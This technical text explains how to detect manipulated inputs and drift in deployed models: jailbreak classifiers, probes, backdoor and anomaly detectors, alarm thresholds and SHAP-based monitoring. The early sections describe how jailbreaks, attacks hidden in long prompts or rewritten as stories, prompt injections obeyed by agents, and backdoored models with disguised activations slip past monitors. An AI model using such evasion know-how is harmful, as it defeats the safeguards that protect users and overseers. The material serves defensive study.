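Cunningham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a two-stage system. A linear probe scores every exchange between a user and the model. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it. They ran the system on real traffic to the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have blocked 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those blocks may have been correct, so the false positive rate was at most about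 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran a language model on every exchange.

The company also had people try to defeat the system, in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single jailbreak that obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions. In 569,000 attempts on an earlier two-stage system without a probe, testers found five serious weaknesses. At that rate, they would have found between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so this is only weak evidence that the new system is more robust, and much weaker than the evidence of savings. The official test of the earlier system also found no jailbreak that worked on every question, but outside experts found one.

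In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes for cyberattack requests work on inputs unlike their training data. They trained most of their probes only on prompts and conversations of ordinary length, then tested them on inputs that included prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table compares a simple linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they instructed to classify the prompts.

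| Error rate | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
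| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because averaging over the whole prompt hides a short harmful passage. If 100 tokens score +5 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which would be +5 here. But a long prompt has many windows, and each one can produce a false alarm. One variant that relied on the highest score flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

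The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Kramár and colleagues also combined it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they used only on the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain. The combination had a lower overall error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The probe also missed 42% of the non-adaptive attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story.

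An operator of a fraud or credit model can't expect the same error rates. A chat model has to represent the subject of a request to answer it, so a probe for harmful subjects has a representation to detect. Manipulated payments may not share a subject, and the operator may have only a few confirmed attacks to train on. Tree ensembles have no activations, so a detector for them would have to use attributions or the leaves that an input reaches. The operator can still use the two-stage design, because it requires only a low-compute score for every case and a higher-compute check for a few. The operator also still needs to test on inputs unlike the training data, because a probe that works on domestic card payments may fail on foreign ones, just as the linear probe failed on long prompts.

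### Comparing new inputs with trusted ones

Unlike probes and SHAP signatures, which usually need examples of attacks, mechanistic anomaly detection needs only examples of normal processing. The operator chooses a set of trusted inputs, records how the model processes them internally, and flags a new input if the model processes it too differently.

One common measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance. If the activations of the trusted inputs have the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, the distance D of new activations h is

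$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Suppose two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. An input that gives both units a value of 1 has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 from the mean. An input that gives one unit 1 and the other −1 has a distance of about 4.5. The second distance is larger because the units normally rise and fall together, even though neither value is unusual on its own.

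Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this and many other measures on models with known unusual behaviour. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The trusted set had only easy questions with four names from Alice's group. The test set had hard questions with other names from both groups, and the detectors had to identify the cases where the model was using the faulty rule.

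On arithmetic, the best detectors had AUCs between 0.98 and 1. On the five other tasks, the average AUC across detectors for Llama was between 0.42 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. In three of these tasks, Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently in the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to in the other two, estimating city populations and judging the sentiment of a text, but detection was still poor. Detectors generally did better on Mistral, but none worked on every task for both models.

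Trying several activation-based measures would not have helped much. Mahalanobis distance scores correlated at 0.97 or more with scores from two other measures, so the three mostly succeeded and failed on the same cases. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the data that used a single name for each mode, probably because detectors could react to the unfamiliar name instead of the faulty reasoning. A bank's detector could make the same mistake by flagging applications from a new branch only because the branch is new.

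Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations, because an attacker may be able to make them look normal. They ask instead whether trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on the new input:

1. They make many slightly altered versions of the model by sampling parameters close to the trained ones.
2. They record each version's loss, a measure of error, on every trusted example. For the new input, where the right answer is unknown, they measure the loss against the original model's own prediction.
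3. They calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on the trusted examples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

For example, suppose four altered models have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. If their losses on a new picture are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 1, which suggests that the model processes both pictures in the same way. Losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 have a correlation of 0 with the trusted ones, so the model probably labels that picture for a different reason.

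Keenan and colleagues mostly tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. They rated defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means stopping every attack without losing accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93 on image models, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. For each detector that produces a score, they chose the threshold that gave the best rating. An operator could not do this without labelled attacks.

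On language models, the method had AUCs of at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor, including one in a model trained to disguise its activations. Four activation-based detectors had AUCs between 0.37 and 0.91 on that model. However, the disguise was designed to evade activation-based detectors and was not adapted to the correlation score.

The evidence on adversarial inputs is preliminary. In one image model, attacked pictures formed separate groups from ordinary ones when the researchers plotted the correlations. The method also requires more computation than activation-based detectors because it has to evaluate many versions of the model, so Keenan and colleagues suggest reserving it for cases that a less demanding detector has already flagged.

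### False alarms when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 involve a manipulated input, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. A false positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 1,000, and about one alarm in twelve would be correct. AmI's reported false positive rate of 9.91% would produce about 99,000 false alarms.

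For half of the alarms to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Even a detector with a high AUC may not achieve this while still catching attacks. Gao tested whether probes could predict when a language-model agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, would follow malicious instructions hidden in its data. One probe had an AUC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions. The sample is small, slightly below the minimum Gao set in advance, but large enough to rule out a high detection rate at that threshold.

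Repeated checks raise each person's chance of a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate p and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A customer who makes 20 genuine card payments a month has a 2% chance of a false alarm that month when p is 0.1%, and an 18% chance when p is 1%. But errors for one customer are rarely independent. Someone with unusual habits may trigger the detector repeatedly, while most customers never do.

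### Choosing a threshold

An operator can choose a threshold based on how many alerts staff can review. If they can handle 1,000 false alarms per million decisions, the false positive rate can be at most 0.1%. The operator scores recent inputs that are known to be genuine and were not used to train the detector, then sets the threshold so that no more than 0.1% of their scores exceed it.

This requires more data than it may seem. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent genuine inputs. The chance that the true false positive rate is still above the target α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this chance to δ or less, Gao shows that the operator needs

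$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With δ at 5%, that means 59 inputs for a target of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The inputs have to be independent, so a hundred payments by one customer do not count as a hundred independent inputs. Using the highest score sets a high threshold, which may let many attacks through. A larger sample allows a lower threshold with the same guarantee.

The operator can also compare the costs of different thresholds. Suppose a review costs £5 and a missed attack £2,000, again with 100 attacks in a million decisions. A threshold with 95% detection and 1% false positives leads to 10,094 reviews and five missed attacks, which cost £60,470 in total. A stricter threshold with 80% detection and 0.1% false positives leads to 1,080 reviews and 20 missed attacks, which cost £45,400. The stricter threshold is cheaper even though it misses four times as many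 attacks. If attackers learn which attacks get through and switch to those, the detection rate will fall and the comparison may change.

Kramár and colleagues made a similar choice, but set their thresholds using weights instead of prices. They counted an error rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the same rate of missed attacks, because nearly all real prompts are harmless. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less weight than missed attacks.

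A threshold can stop working when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying language models with updated versions. In ten of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 151,000 false alarms in the bank's million decisions. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so an operator who monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

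The remedy is simple if the operator has kept a set of genuine inputs. Shire and Kim ran such inputs through the updated model and set a new threshold from their scores. In all nine comparisons in the first part of their study, this brought the false positive rate back to its target without any new labels. The stored inputs need protection, because when harmful prompts made up 1% of a set of 1,000, the new threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts. Even with a clean set, the procedure restores only the false positive rate, so the operator still has to measure detection again with labelled attacks.

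### Handling a flagged case

If only one alarm in twelve is an attack, refusing every flagged applicant would mostly punish honest people. A second check can remove many of the false alarms before the bank refuses anyone. Suppose a more resource-intensive detector examines the 10,094 flagged cases in the bank's example, recognises 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the genuine cases as attacks. About 86 attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so almost half of the remaining alarms are attacks.

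That calculation optimistically assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated. The operator can make them less related by choosing a second detector that works differently from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks correlated less with a separate language model's scores than the scores of two such language models correlated with each other. They also found that combining the probe with a language model worked better than combining the two language models.

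Reviewers of the remaining cases need evidence from outside the model, because a manipulated credit file can contain the same numbers as an honest one. The most useful checks concern features that are easy to change. A lender could ask the applicant for statements from other lenders, a bank could ask a customer to confirm a payment, and a radiologist could read the original scan without seeing the model's answer. The applicant should have a chance to explain the discrepancy but does not need to know the detector's exact score, which would help an attacker adjust the next attempt. The operator should also link repeated attempts by the same person and limit their number, since an attack that usually fails may succeed after enough tries.

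Reviewing flagged cases doesn't reveal missed attacks, and reviewing a random sample of the rest rarely does. If the detector misses five attacks among 990,000 unflagged cases, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of containing one. A better way to measure misses is to submit test attacks regularly, including adaptive ones, and count how many the detector catches.

Each review should leave a record of the input, score, threshold, model version and outcome. These records are particularly useful when the number of alarms suddenly rises, which may be due to a wave of attacks or to a group of honest customers who are new to the detector. If reviewers find that nearly all the additional cases are genuine, the operator should update the trusted examples and check whether the model's decisions for these customers are still accurate.

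## Detecting drift by comparing explanations over time

The detectors that flag manipulated inputs examine one case at a time. Drift is harder to find that way because each new applicant may look ordinary even when applicants as a group have changed. An operator instead compares a batch of recent cases with a batch from when the model was developed. The operator can compare inputs, outputs or feature attributions, all without outcome labels. Mougan and colleagues call a difference between the two batches' attributions "explanation shift".

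### How the detector works

Their method trains a second model to tell the two batches apart:

1. Set aside reference cases that the decision model did not see in training.
2. Compute attributions for these cases and for the new ones.
3. Label the reference cases 0 and the new cases 1, and train a classifier to predict the label from the attributions alone.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on cases left out of its own training. An AUC near 0.5 means that it found no change.
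5. If the AUC is clearly higher, use the classifier's coefficients to see which features' attributions differ.

The reference cases have to be ones the decision model was not trained on. A model may treat its training cases differently from new ones, and the detector could then report overfitting as drift.

Suppose the lender's applicants change so that mean income rises by 0.3 and mean utilisation by 0.2. With weights of 2 and −3, the average contribution of income changes by +0.6 and that of utilisation by −0.6. These changes cancel, so the distribution of scores and the share of applicants approved stay the same, and monitoring the scores would not reveal the change. If the features are normally distributed, a classifier trained on the contributions to distinguish earlier applicants from later ones would reach an AUC of about 0.60.

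With enough data, a logistic regression would have coefficients of about 0.15 for income, −0.07 for utilisation and 0 for years at address. These correctly identify the two features that changed, but make income look twice as important, even though each feature moved the average score by 0.6. The coefficients differ in size because utilisation's contributions vary more between applicants, which makes the same change stand out less. An operator should therefore also report the change in each feature's average contribution, in points of the score.

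The AUC has a similar limitation because it measures how easily a classifier can separate the batches, not how much the lender's decisions have changed. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations in either years at address or utilisation would also give an AUC of about 0.60, but the shift in years at address would move the average score by 0.36 points and the shift in utilisation by 1.08.

Both batches also need the same baseline. Recalculating each feature's mean from every new batch would reset all the average contributions to 0 and hide the shift. An appendix example in Mougan and colleagues subtracts each batch's own mean and concludes that the attributions differ, although their distributions are identical under that formula. The conclusion would be correct with a fixed baseline.

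### Inputs, scores and contributions compared

The table shows what the lender would find by testing the scores, each input separately, or each contribution separately. The contributions are interventional Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

| Change among applicants | Inputs | Scores | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 0.3 | Change | Change | Change |
| Income rises by 0.3 and utilisation by 0.2 | Change | No change | Change |
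| Recent enquiries, which the score ignores, rise | Change | No change | No change |
| Correlation between income and utilisation goes from 0 to −0.5 | No change | Change | No change |

None of the three would change if the same kinds of applicants simply began to default more often, which is concept drift.

Mougan and colleagues give an example of shifts that cancel. The model adds two features, one uniform between 0 and 1 and the other uniform between 1 and 2, and the features swap ranges in the new data. The output has a triangular distribution between 1 and 3, with a peak at 2, not the uniform distribution they state. Their conclusion still holds, because the output has the same distribution before and after the swap while both features' contributions change.

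A shift that cancels out may be harmless. If higher income offsets higher utilisation as the model's weights imply, the lender's approvals are as sound as before. But the lender is now approving a different mix of people, so it has reason to check whether that relationship still holds.

Mougan and colleagues trained a model on three features to predict an outcome that did not depend on the third, then raised that feature by 1 in the new data. The input test detected the change, but the tests on predictions and attributions did not. Monitoring attributions can therefore avoid some of the alarms that input monitoring raises about changes in features the model does not use.

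For the lender's linear score, this is most of the benefit, because a test on contributions has no more power than a test on the three inputs it uses. In a model with interactions, a feature's contribution also depends on the values of other features, so the distribution of its contributions can change even when no single input's distribution does.

### Tests on synthetic data

In an experiment first published in 2022, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict the product of two independent features, X₁·X₂, plus a little noise. They then raised the correlation between the features to 0.2 without changing either feature's distribution. With 50,000 cases in each batch, tests on the inputs detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same test on the SHAP values detected significant changes (p = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸).

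These p-values are tiny partly because the sample is large. The same difference between two batches of 500 would give a p-value of about 0.03. The example is also weak evidence on whether attributions detect drift better than outputs do. For an exact product of two independent features with means of 0, each interventional contribution is half the prediction. The average product rises from 0 to 0.2 with the correlation, so a test on the predictions would also detect the change.

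A second experiment, where Y = X₁·X₂ + X₃, allows a fairer comparison. Mougan and colleagues increased the correlation between X₁ and X₂ in steps and recorded how closely each method's result followed the increase. A value of 1 in this table means the result rose linearly with the size of the shift.

| What the method compares | Correlation with the size of the shift |
|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 |
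| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 |
| Ranking of features by attribution | 0.52 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 |

Attributions detected drift only slightly better than predictions did. They did much better than inputs, but the type of detector may explain part of that gap. The detector for attributions was a logistic regression, which cannot detect a change in correlation alone when applied to inputs. If the detector for inputs was also a logistic regression, a tree-based one might have done much better.

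Input monitoring worked well when the shift moved individual features. Mougan and colleagues trained income models on white respondents to a US survey, then added a growing share of respondents from a group missing from the training data. For boosted trees, a simple test on inputs had a correlation of 0.99 with that share, compared with 0.98 for attributions. Mougan Navarro calls the difference statistically insignificant.

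The result also depends on the models. In 42 combinations of decision model and detector applied to the same shift, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. Trees with one or two levels barely reacted to the new group, probably because they used few of the features that differed. An operator therefore cannot reuse one model's alarm threshold for another.

### The census test

Mougan and colleagues also trained boosted trees on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They applied the model to 2018 data from California and six other places, and trained a separate detector for each. The 2018 California data was closest to the original data, and the Puerto Rico data was furthest from it.

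To find the features responsible, they repeatedly drew random subsets of each dataset, 1,000 from California in 2014 and 1,000 from each of the others, and compared the detectors' coefficients. For Puerto Rico, place of birth had the largest distance, 0.81, followed by occupation at 0.31. For California in 2018, no feature exceeded 0.10. Place of birth is a plausible cause, since most people in Puerto Rico were born there and few Californians were.

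The 2023 preprint reports the Puerto Rico result for a different task, predicting commutes of more than 20 minutes, and identifies citizenship as the main feature. The general pattern is therefore more certain than which feature drives it.

The test shows that the detector can separate populations that plainly differ and ranks a four-year gap in one state below a move to another place. It does not show whether the income predictions became less accurate, although the census data include the incomes needed to check. The 2022 paper suggested that explanation shift could be a better indicator of falling performance than shifts in inputs or predictions, but it did not measure performance either. The later versions make a narrower claim, and *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that Mougan and colleagues now distinguish detecting a shift from predicting a loss of performance.

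### Which Shapley version to monitor

The last row of the first table shows that interventional attributions can miss a change in the correlation between features. If income and utilisation become correlated but their individual distributions stay the same, their contributions are still 2 times income and −3 times utilisation, so the distribution of each contribution also stays the same. This is true of any additive model, because each contribution depends on only one feature.

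Testing both contributions together does not help if the classifier is a logistic regression. The old and new batches have the same centre and differ only in shape, so no straight line separates them and the AUC stays at 0.5. A tree-based classifier could learn that high income now occurs more often with low utilisation. A test on the scores would also detect the change, because their standard deviation rises from 3.7 to 4.5, even though half of the applicants still score above 0.

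Mougan and colleagues use observational attributions to show that Shapley values can detect a change in correlation. If two standardised features have weights a and b and a correlation of ρ, the observational contribution of the first is

$$\phi_1 = a x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(b x_1 - a x_2)$$

When ρ is 0, this equals the interventional value. With a correlation of −0.5, income's contribution becomes 2.75·income + 0.5·utilisation, and its standard deviation rises from 2 to about 2.5. For the refused applicant, income's contribution goes from +1.0 to about +1.8 and utilisation's from −2.4 to about −3.2, while the score stays the same.

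This works only if the analyst re-estimates the correlation from the new batch. If ρ stays at its old value of 0, the formula gives the interventional values, which don't reflect the change in correlation. But re-estimating everything from the new batch also resets the means, which hides the shift in average income and utilisation, so one set of observational values cannot show both changes.

Observational values can also cause false alarms about features the model does not use, such as recent enquiries, which have a correlation of 0.5 with utilisation. If the credit bureau starts to count an additional type of enquiry and everyone's value rises by 1, the average observational contribution of enquiries falls by 0.75 and that of utilisation rises by 0.75, while the interventional values do not change. This problem could not arise in the unused-feature test by Mougan and colleagues because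 the third feature was independent of the others.

For tree models, Mougan and colleagues used a variant of TreeSHAP that approximates the observational version. It weights each branch by the share of training cases that followed it. A feature that no tree splits on always gets a SHAP value of 0, and the weights stay fixed after training, so this variant avoids both the false alarm and the moving baseline. For linear models, they used a version that accounts for correlations, which can cause the false alarm.

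Interventional values with a fixed reference sample are therefore the better default for monitoring, combined with a test on the scores. *FMMO* (2026) adds a check on the inputs as a group. It compresses the reference inputs to a few dimensions and reconstructs them, then does the same to new inputs. If features have become correlated in a new way, the reconstruction error changes. *FMMO* also fits a simple surrogate model to the whole population, because averaging local attributions can hide interactions.

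### Windows, sample sizes and thresholds

A monitoring window is the period from which the operator takes the new batch. It has to be long enough to provide enough cases, because the detector's AUC varies by chance even if nothing has changed. With n test cases from each batch and no real difference between the batches, the standard deviation of the AUC is about 1/√(6n).

| Test cases from each batch | Range of 95% of AUCs if nothing has changed |
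|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.46 to 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 0.496 to 0.504 |

The lender's shift, which had an AUC of 0.60, would be indistinguishable from chance with 50 test cases but easy to detect with 500. With 50,000, even an AUC of 0.505 would be statistically significant, although a shift of less than 0.02 standard deviations in one feature can produce it. An alarm should therefore also require a minimum change in the average contributions or in the share of approvals, based on how large a change the lender would act on.

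Mougan and colleagues use half of the cases to train the detector and half to test it, so 500 test cases require a batch of 1,000. A lender with 40 applications a day needs 25 days to collect that many. If applicants change on day 21, only a fifth of the batch shows the change, and a rise in income of 0.3 averages only 0.06 across the batch. A payment company with a million transactions a day can avoid this delay by using hourly windows.

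The choice of reference data also affects what the operator can find. If the lender compares each month with the previous one, a fall in income of 0.03 standard deviations a month may never trigger an alarm, although it adds up to 0.36 over a year. Comparing each month with a fixed batch of data from development would reveal the fall. Month-to-month comparison is better suited to sudden faults, such as a supplier starting to report income in a different currency. If applicants vary by season, it may be better to compare December with the previous December than with November.

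To set a threshold, the operator can split the reference data at random into two batches of the usual size, run the whole procedure and record the AUC. Repeating this a thousand times and taking the 99th percentile gives a threshold that random variation exceeds 1% of the time. A weekly check would then raise a false alarm about once every two years, though probably more often in practice, because real weeks differ more than random halves of one dataset do. Past weeks in which the model is known to have worked well give a more realistic threshold.

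Using one classifier for all the features also limits false alarms. Testing 20 independent features separately at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

One reason to prefer SHAP to LIME for computing attributions on large batches is speed. Mougan Navarro found that the two methods detected shifts about equally well, but LIME took far longer.

### Commercial monitoring tools

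Amazon SageMaker Clarify, part of Amazon's platform for building and running models, compares the order of features by importance instead of the full distributions. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the formula. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the features in order of their attribution in the training data, f′₁, f′₂ and so on the same features in their order in live data, and a(f) the attribution of feature f in the training data. The score, called normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), is

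$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The drift score in Amazon SageMaker Clarify equals 1 if the features, ranked by attribution, are in the same order in live data as in training data. Clarify raises an alert if the score falls below 0.90. In an AWS example, a college admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for school grades and 0.05 for class rank. In live data the order reverses, so the score is 0.69 and Clarify raises an alert.

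For the lender, the features rank in importance as utilisation (2.4), income (1.6) and years at address (0.8). This order stays the same when mean income rises by 0.3 and mean utilisation by 0.2, so the score is 1. Even if income overtook utilisation, the score would fall only to 0.92 and Clarify would not raise an alert. It would raise one only if utilisation fell to last place or years at address rose to first.

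The measure is simple to compute and ignores small fluctuations, but it discards most of the information in the attributions. In the experiments with missing groups, Mougan and colleagues found that it often stopped responding once the new group made up more than 20% to 40% of the data.

Clarify's monitoring runs through SageMaker Model Monitor, which Amazon closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. A list of service changes from Classmethod (2026) gives the same date for Clarify itself. Existing customers can keep using Model Monitor, but it will not get new features. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends replacing it with tools built partly on the open-source packages Evidently AI and MLflow. The guide states that these tools cover attribution drift, but its instructions deal only with data quality, model quality and bias.

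One of the replacement tools raises an alert by default when more than 30% of the input features drift. For a model with ten inputs, drift in four that barely affect its predictions would trigger an alert, while a large change in the most important input alone would not. An operator who moves to these tools and wants to monitor attributions may have to build that monitoring separately.

Google's equivalent is part of Vertex AI, which Google Cloud is moving into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* defines skew as a difference between live attributions and those from the training data, and drift as a change in live attributions over time. The tool checks recent cases for both every 24 hours by default, or as often as every hour, and the operator can log only a sample of requests to reduce costs.

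Google's default alert threshold for each feature is a distance of 0.3 between input distributions. For numerical inputs, Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* lists the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for non-overlapping ones. If a feature is normally distributed and only its mean changes, the mean has to move by about 1.4 standard deviations to reach 0.3. The lender's changes of 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations give divergences of less than 0.02. An operator who applied the same default to attributions would miss these changes too, so operators need to set the threshold from their own data.

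Google Cloud also suggests monitoring the total attribution of related features, such as all those that describe the type of loan. This reduces the number of tests and avoids alarms when importance moves from one feature to a near-duplicate. But changes within a group can cancel out. If the lender grouped income with utilisation, the +0.6 and −0.6 would add up to 0 and the group's average would not change.

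## Drift that explanation monitoring does not detect

Comparing attributions over time can show that the lender's applicants have changed, but not that applicants with the same incomes, debts and address histories have begun to default more often. The latter is pure concept drift, meaning concept drift with unchanged inputs, and a better attribution method would not help to detect it.

### Why attributions miss pure concept drift

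An attribution depends only on the model f and the input x, which is how Mougan and colleagues define it: S(f, x). A monitor takes the attributions of a batch of cases x₁ to xₙ and computes some statistic from them, such as the AUC of the explanation shift detector:

T = g(S(f, x₁), …, S(f, xₙ))

This formula does not use outcomes, so if the model and P(X) stay the same, the distribution of T does too, however much P(Y|X) changes. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate will therefore raise an alarm 1% of the time, whether or not this drift has occurred.

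The argument also applies to scores, activations and probe outputs, because these too depend only on the model and the input. It holds even with full access to the model's parameters. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) similarly proves that, under pure concept drift, monitors that predict the model's error on each case and combine the predictions do no better than chance.

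Suppose the lender earns £600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £5,400 on a default. It breaks even on borrowers with a 10% chance of default, so it set the cut-off at 0, the score at which 10% of applicants default. Then interest rates increase, and the default rate at that score rises to 15%. An applicant with the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) still scores +0.2, made up of +1.0 from income, −1.2 from utilisation and +0.4 from years at address. If the same kinds of people apply as before, the distribution of every contribution stays the same.

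However, the right cut-off is now higher. If the odds of default have risen by the same factor at every score, and each extra point halves them, the lender now breaks even at a score of about 0.67. About 7% of applicants score between 0 and 0.67. The lender still approves them, and loses about £10,000 on them for every 1,000 applications it receives.

Once new outcomes are available, a developer can detect concept drift by training a second model on them and comparing its attributions with those of the old model. Mougan Navarro did this with two synthetic outcomes, X₁²·X₂ and X₁·X₂², each with some noise. Tests found no difference in the inputs, the outcomes or the predictions, but the SHAP values of the two models differed. A developer who has the new outcomes can also measure the old model's errors directly, so the comparison is more useful for finding out what changed than for detecting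 the drift.

### Simulated drift in fraud and credit data

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (April 2026), Solozobov took 590,540 online payments made over 182 days, trained a logistic regression on the first 30 days, and monitored its inputs, scores and uncertainty over five later windows. To simulate concept drift, he left the inputs unchanged and relabelled a growing share of the fraudulent payments as legitimate. Recorded fraud fell from 3.6% of payments in the first monitored window to 0.2% in the last. The model's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, fell from 0.162 to 0.008. Every monitor gave the same readings as it did without the relabelling, so none detected the drift in any of the five windows.

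This outcome was certain in advance because none of the monitors used the labels. The experiment confirms that the software works as intended, but it adds no evidence for the theory, which is already proved. The experiment did not monitor attributions, though the proof covers them too. The simulated drift is also odd, because payments that used to be fraudulent become harmless, whereas a bank mainly fears the reverse.

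In a companion study of 1.37 million Lending Club loans, Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored it in one window for each of the next ten years. Flipping up to 25% of the labels that record whether a loan defaulted again changed none of the monitors' readings. Two further simulations added the same noise to three inputs, and one of them also flipped up to 20% of the labels. The monitors raised the same alarms in both, so the size of an alarm computed without labels does not indicate how much harm the drift has done.

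On the loan data, the combined alarm also had the opposite problem of staying on. Without any simulated drift, it reached its "critical" level in 2011 and remained there until the data ended in 2018, because borrowers and lending standards really had changed since 2008. During those years, it could not have alerted anyone to a new change.

### Fraud that resembles genuine payments

Fraudsters have a reason to cause this kind of drift. Once a bank blocks large purchases from new devices, they can switch to payments that look like those of legitimate customers.

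The earlier fraud detector catches half of the 10,000 fraudulent payments in a million and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. If the fraudsters learn to copy genuine payments exactly, the detector flags only 2% of their payments too, so its recall falls from 50% to 2%. The total number of alerts falls from 24,800 to 20,000.

The old kind of fraud has disappeared from the inputs, so this is not quite pure concept drift. But the change affects at most 1% of payments, and staff could easily mistake a drop in alerts for a drop in fraud. Even this sign may disappear if genuine customers start making purchases that resemble the old fraud, for example before a holiday. A fraudster can also persuade customers to send the money themselves, in which case the payment comes with the real customer's device, location and login details.

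Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models is the most promising label-free signal of such attacks. But the disagreement between two fixed models also depends only on the inputs, so the proof still applies. A second model can help if it was trained on more recent outcomes, which someone has to collect.

### Stable rankings and falling accuracy

Attribution monitoring can also miss drift that does change the inputs, if the operator checks only which features rank highest. *FMMO* (September 2026) gives several examples, using random forests and boosted trees trained on five datasets: records of criminal defendants (COMPAS), German credit applications, crime in US communities, US household spending, and synthetic data. Some tests added Gaussian noise to the inputs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Others used uniform noise, which multiplied each feature by a random factor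 between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down. The researchers also trained models on household spending from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on 2020 data without added noise.

The comparison used the top features by average absolute SHAP value before and after the change. Overlap (the Jaccard similarity) is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Rank agreement is the share of positions that hold the same feature. If the top five go from A, B, C, D, E to A, C, B, D, F, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%, and the rank agreement is 2/5, or 40%.

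The table shows some of the results for random forests, using the top five features.

| Data and noise | AUC before | AUC after | Overlap | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian | 0.947 | 0.846 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic, uniform | 0.947 | 0.908 | 67% | 80% |
| COMPAS, uniform | 0.708 | 0.707 | 100% | 60% |
| Household spending, Gaussian | 0.870 | 0.870 | 100% | 100% |
| German credit, Gaussian | 0.757 | 0.757 | 100% | 100% |

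The largest performance loss in the table occurred with no change in the feature ranking, while on COMPAS the ranking changed but performance barely did. Some of the other published figures need checking. For example, one top-five overlap is reported as 55.56%, which is impossible for two lists of five features.

The rankings may stay stable simply because a ranking discards the size of the attributions. The researchers argue instead that they stay stable because local explanations fit a simple model around each case, but that is true of LIME and not of TreeSHAP, the method they used.

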